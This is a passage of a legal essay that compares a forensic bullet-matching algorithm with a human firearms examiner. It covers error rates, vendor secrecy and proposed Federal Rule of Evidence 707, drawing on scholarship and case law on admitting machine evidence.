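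The complaint about unequal treatment is more convincing here. If the judge excluded the algorithm because of its 2% error rate and admitted the examiner because she had no error rate to report, laboratories would have a reason not to measure error rates. The jury could also combine the 2% with the algorithm's sensitivity and the base rate to work out how likely a declared match is to be wrong, which nobody can do for the examiner without her error rate.

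Other scholars want a more demanding standard for machines. In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics*, Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2023) would make the government justify any use of forensic AI that people can't understand, and they dispute the common assumption that such systems are more accurate than interpretable ones. On this view, the examiner's lack of a known error rate is a reason to doubt her, and it doesn't show that the algorithm's 2% error rate is good enough. The algorithm might be acceptable for choosing which guns to investigate but not as the main evidence in a murder trial.

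Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that when many institutions use the same algorithm, it can repeatedly shut out the same people for arbitrary reasons. Replacing many examiners with the bullet algorithm wouldn't change the expected number of errors if the average error rate stayed the same. In 10,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns, the algorithm would make about 200 false matches, and so would a hundred examiners with an average false positive rate of 2%.

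Scale does make the errors harder to catch by repetition. Running the same algorithm again on the 200 false matches will produce the same 200. A second examiner whose errors were independent of the first one's would wrongly confirm only about four, though examiners with the same training may share more errors than that. But once someone finds a flaw in a program, laboratories can correct it and rerun every affected case, which they can't do with a mistaken habit an examiner has had for 20 years.

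Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that cross-examination can expose a witness's dishonesty or poor memory but does little to reveal a flaw in a program's design. She therefore proposed other safeguards, such as letting the opposing side examine and test the machine before trial. The defence could then run the bullet algorithm on thousands of pairs like the one in the case, a more thorough test than anyone could give the examiner.

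Vendors may refuse access to their software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), Cybergenetics, which sells the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele, opposed giving the defendant its source code, saying it was a trade secret. A New Jersey appeals court ordered access under protective conditions. If the bullet algorithm's vendor had run the 1,000-pair test itself and let nobody repeat it, a judge would have good reason to give the 2% figure less weight.

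A third group would apply the same test to people and machines. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*. The retired federal judge Paul Grimm also seems to favour holding machine evidence to courts' existing standards for experts, according to the law firm BLB&G (2026). Despite her concerns about cross-examination, Roth told Furman's committee that admitting an AI's analysis without Rule 702's scrutiny was untenable.

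The witness who had found no cases argued that Rule 707 should be independent of Rule 702. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section, objects that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That is true, but a false match can mislead a jury however the output is classified. The committee also had a practical reason to keep one standard. Because experts often rely on AI, a single opinion might have to satisfy both standards if they were separate.

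Under a single test for humans and machines, the judge would ask whether the algorithm's 1,000 test pairs resembled the bullets in the case. If all the test bullets were clean and the one from the crime scene is a fragment, the 2% error rate may be far too low. The examiner could cite studies of other firearms examiners, but the prosecution would have to show that those studies apply to her and to this kind of evidence. A bite-mark examiner would have no comparable support, and a judge who applied the test strictly would exclude the testimony.

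This is the most defensible of the three positions, but using the same words for people and machines wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Under a committee note from 2000, an expert who relies on experience may satisfy Rule 702 by explaining how that experience leads to a reliable conclusion. Under the draft note to Rule 707, an algorithm that nobody can explain would ordinarily need studies showing a low error rate. But the examiner may also be unable to explain fully how she recognises a match. A judge who wanted to treat the examiner and the algorithm equally could ask the laboratory to test the examiner on the same 1,000 pairs, mixed with pairs that do match, and report her false matches and inconclusive answers alongside the algorithm's.
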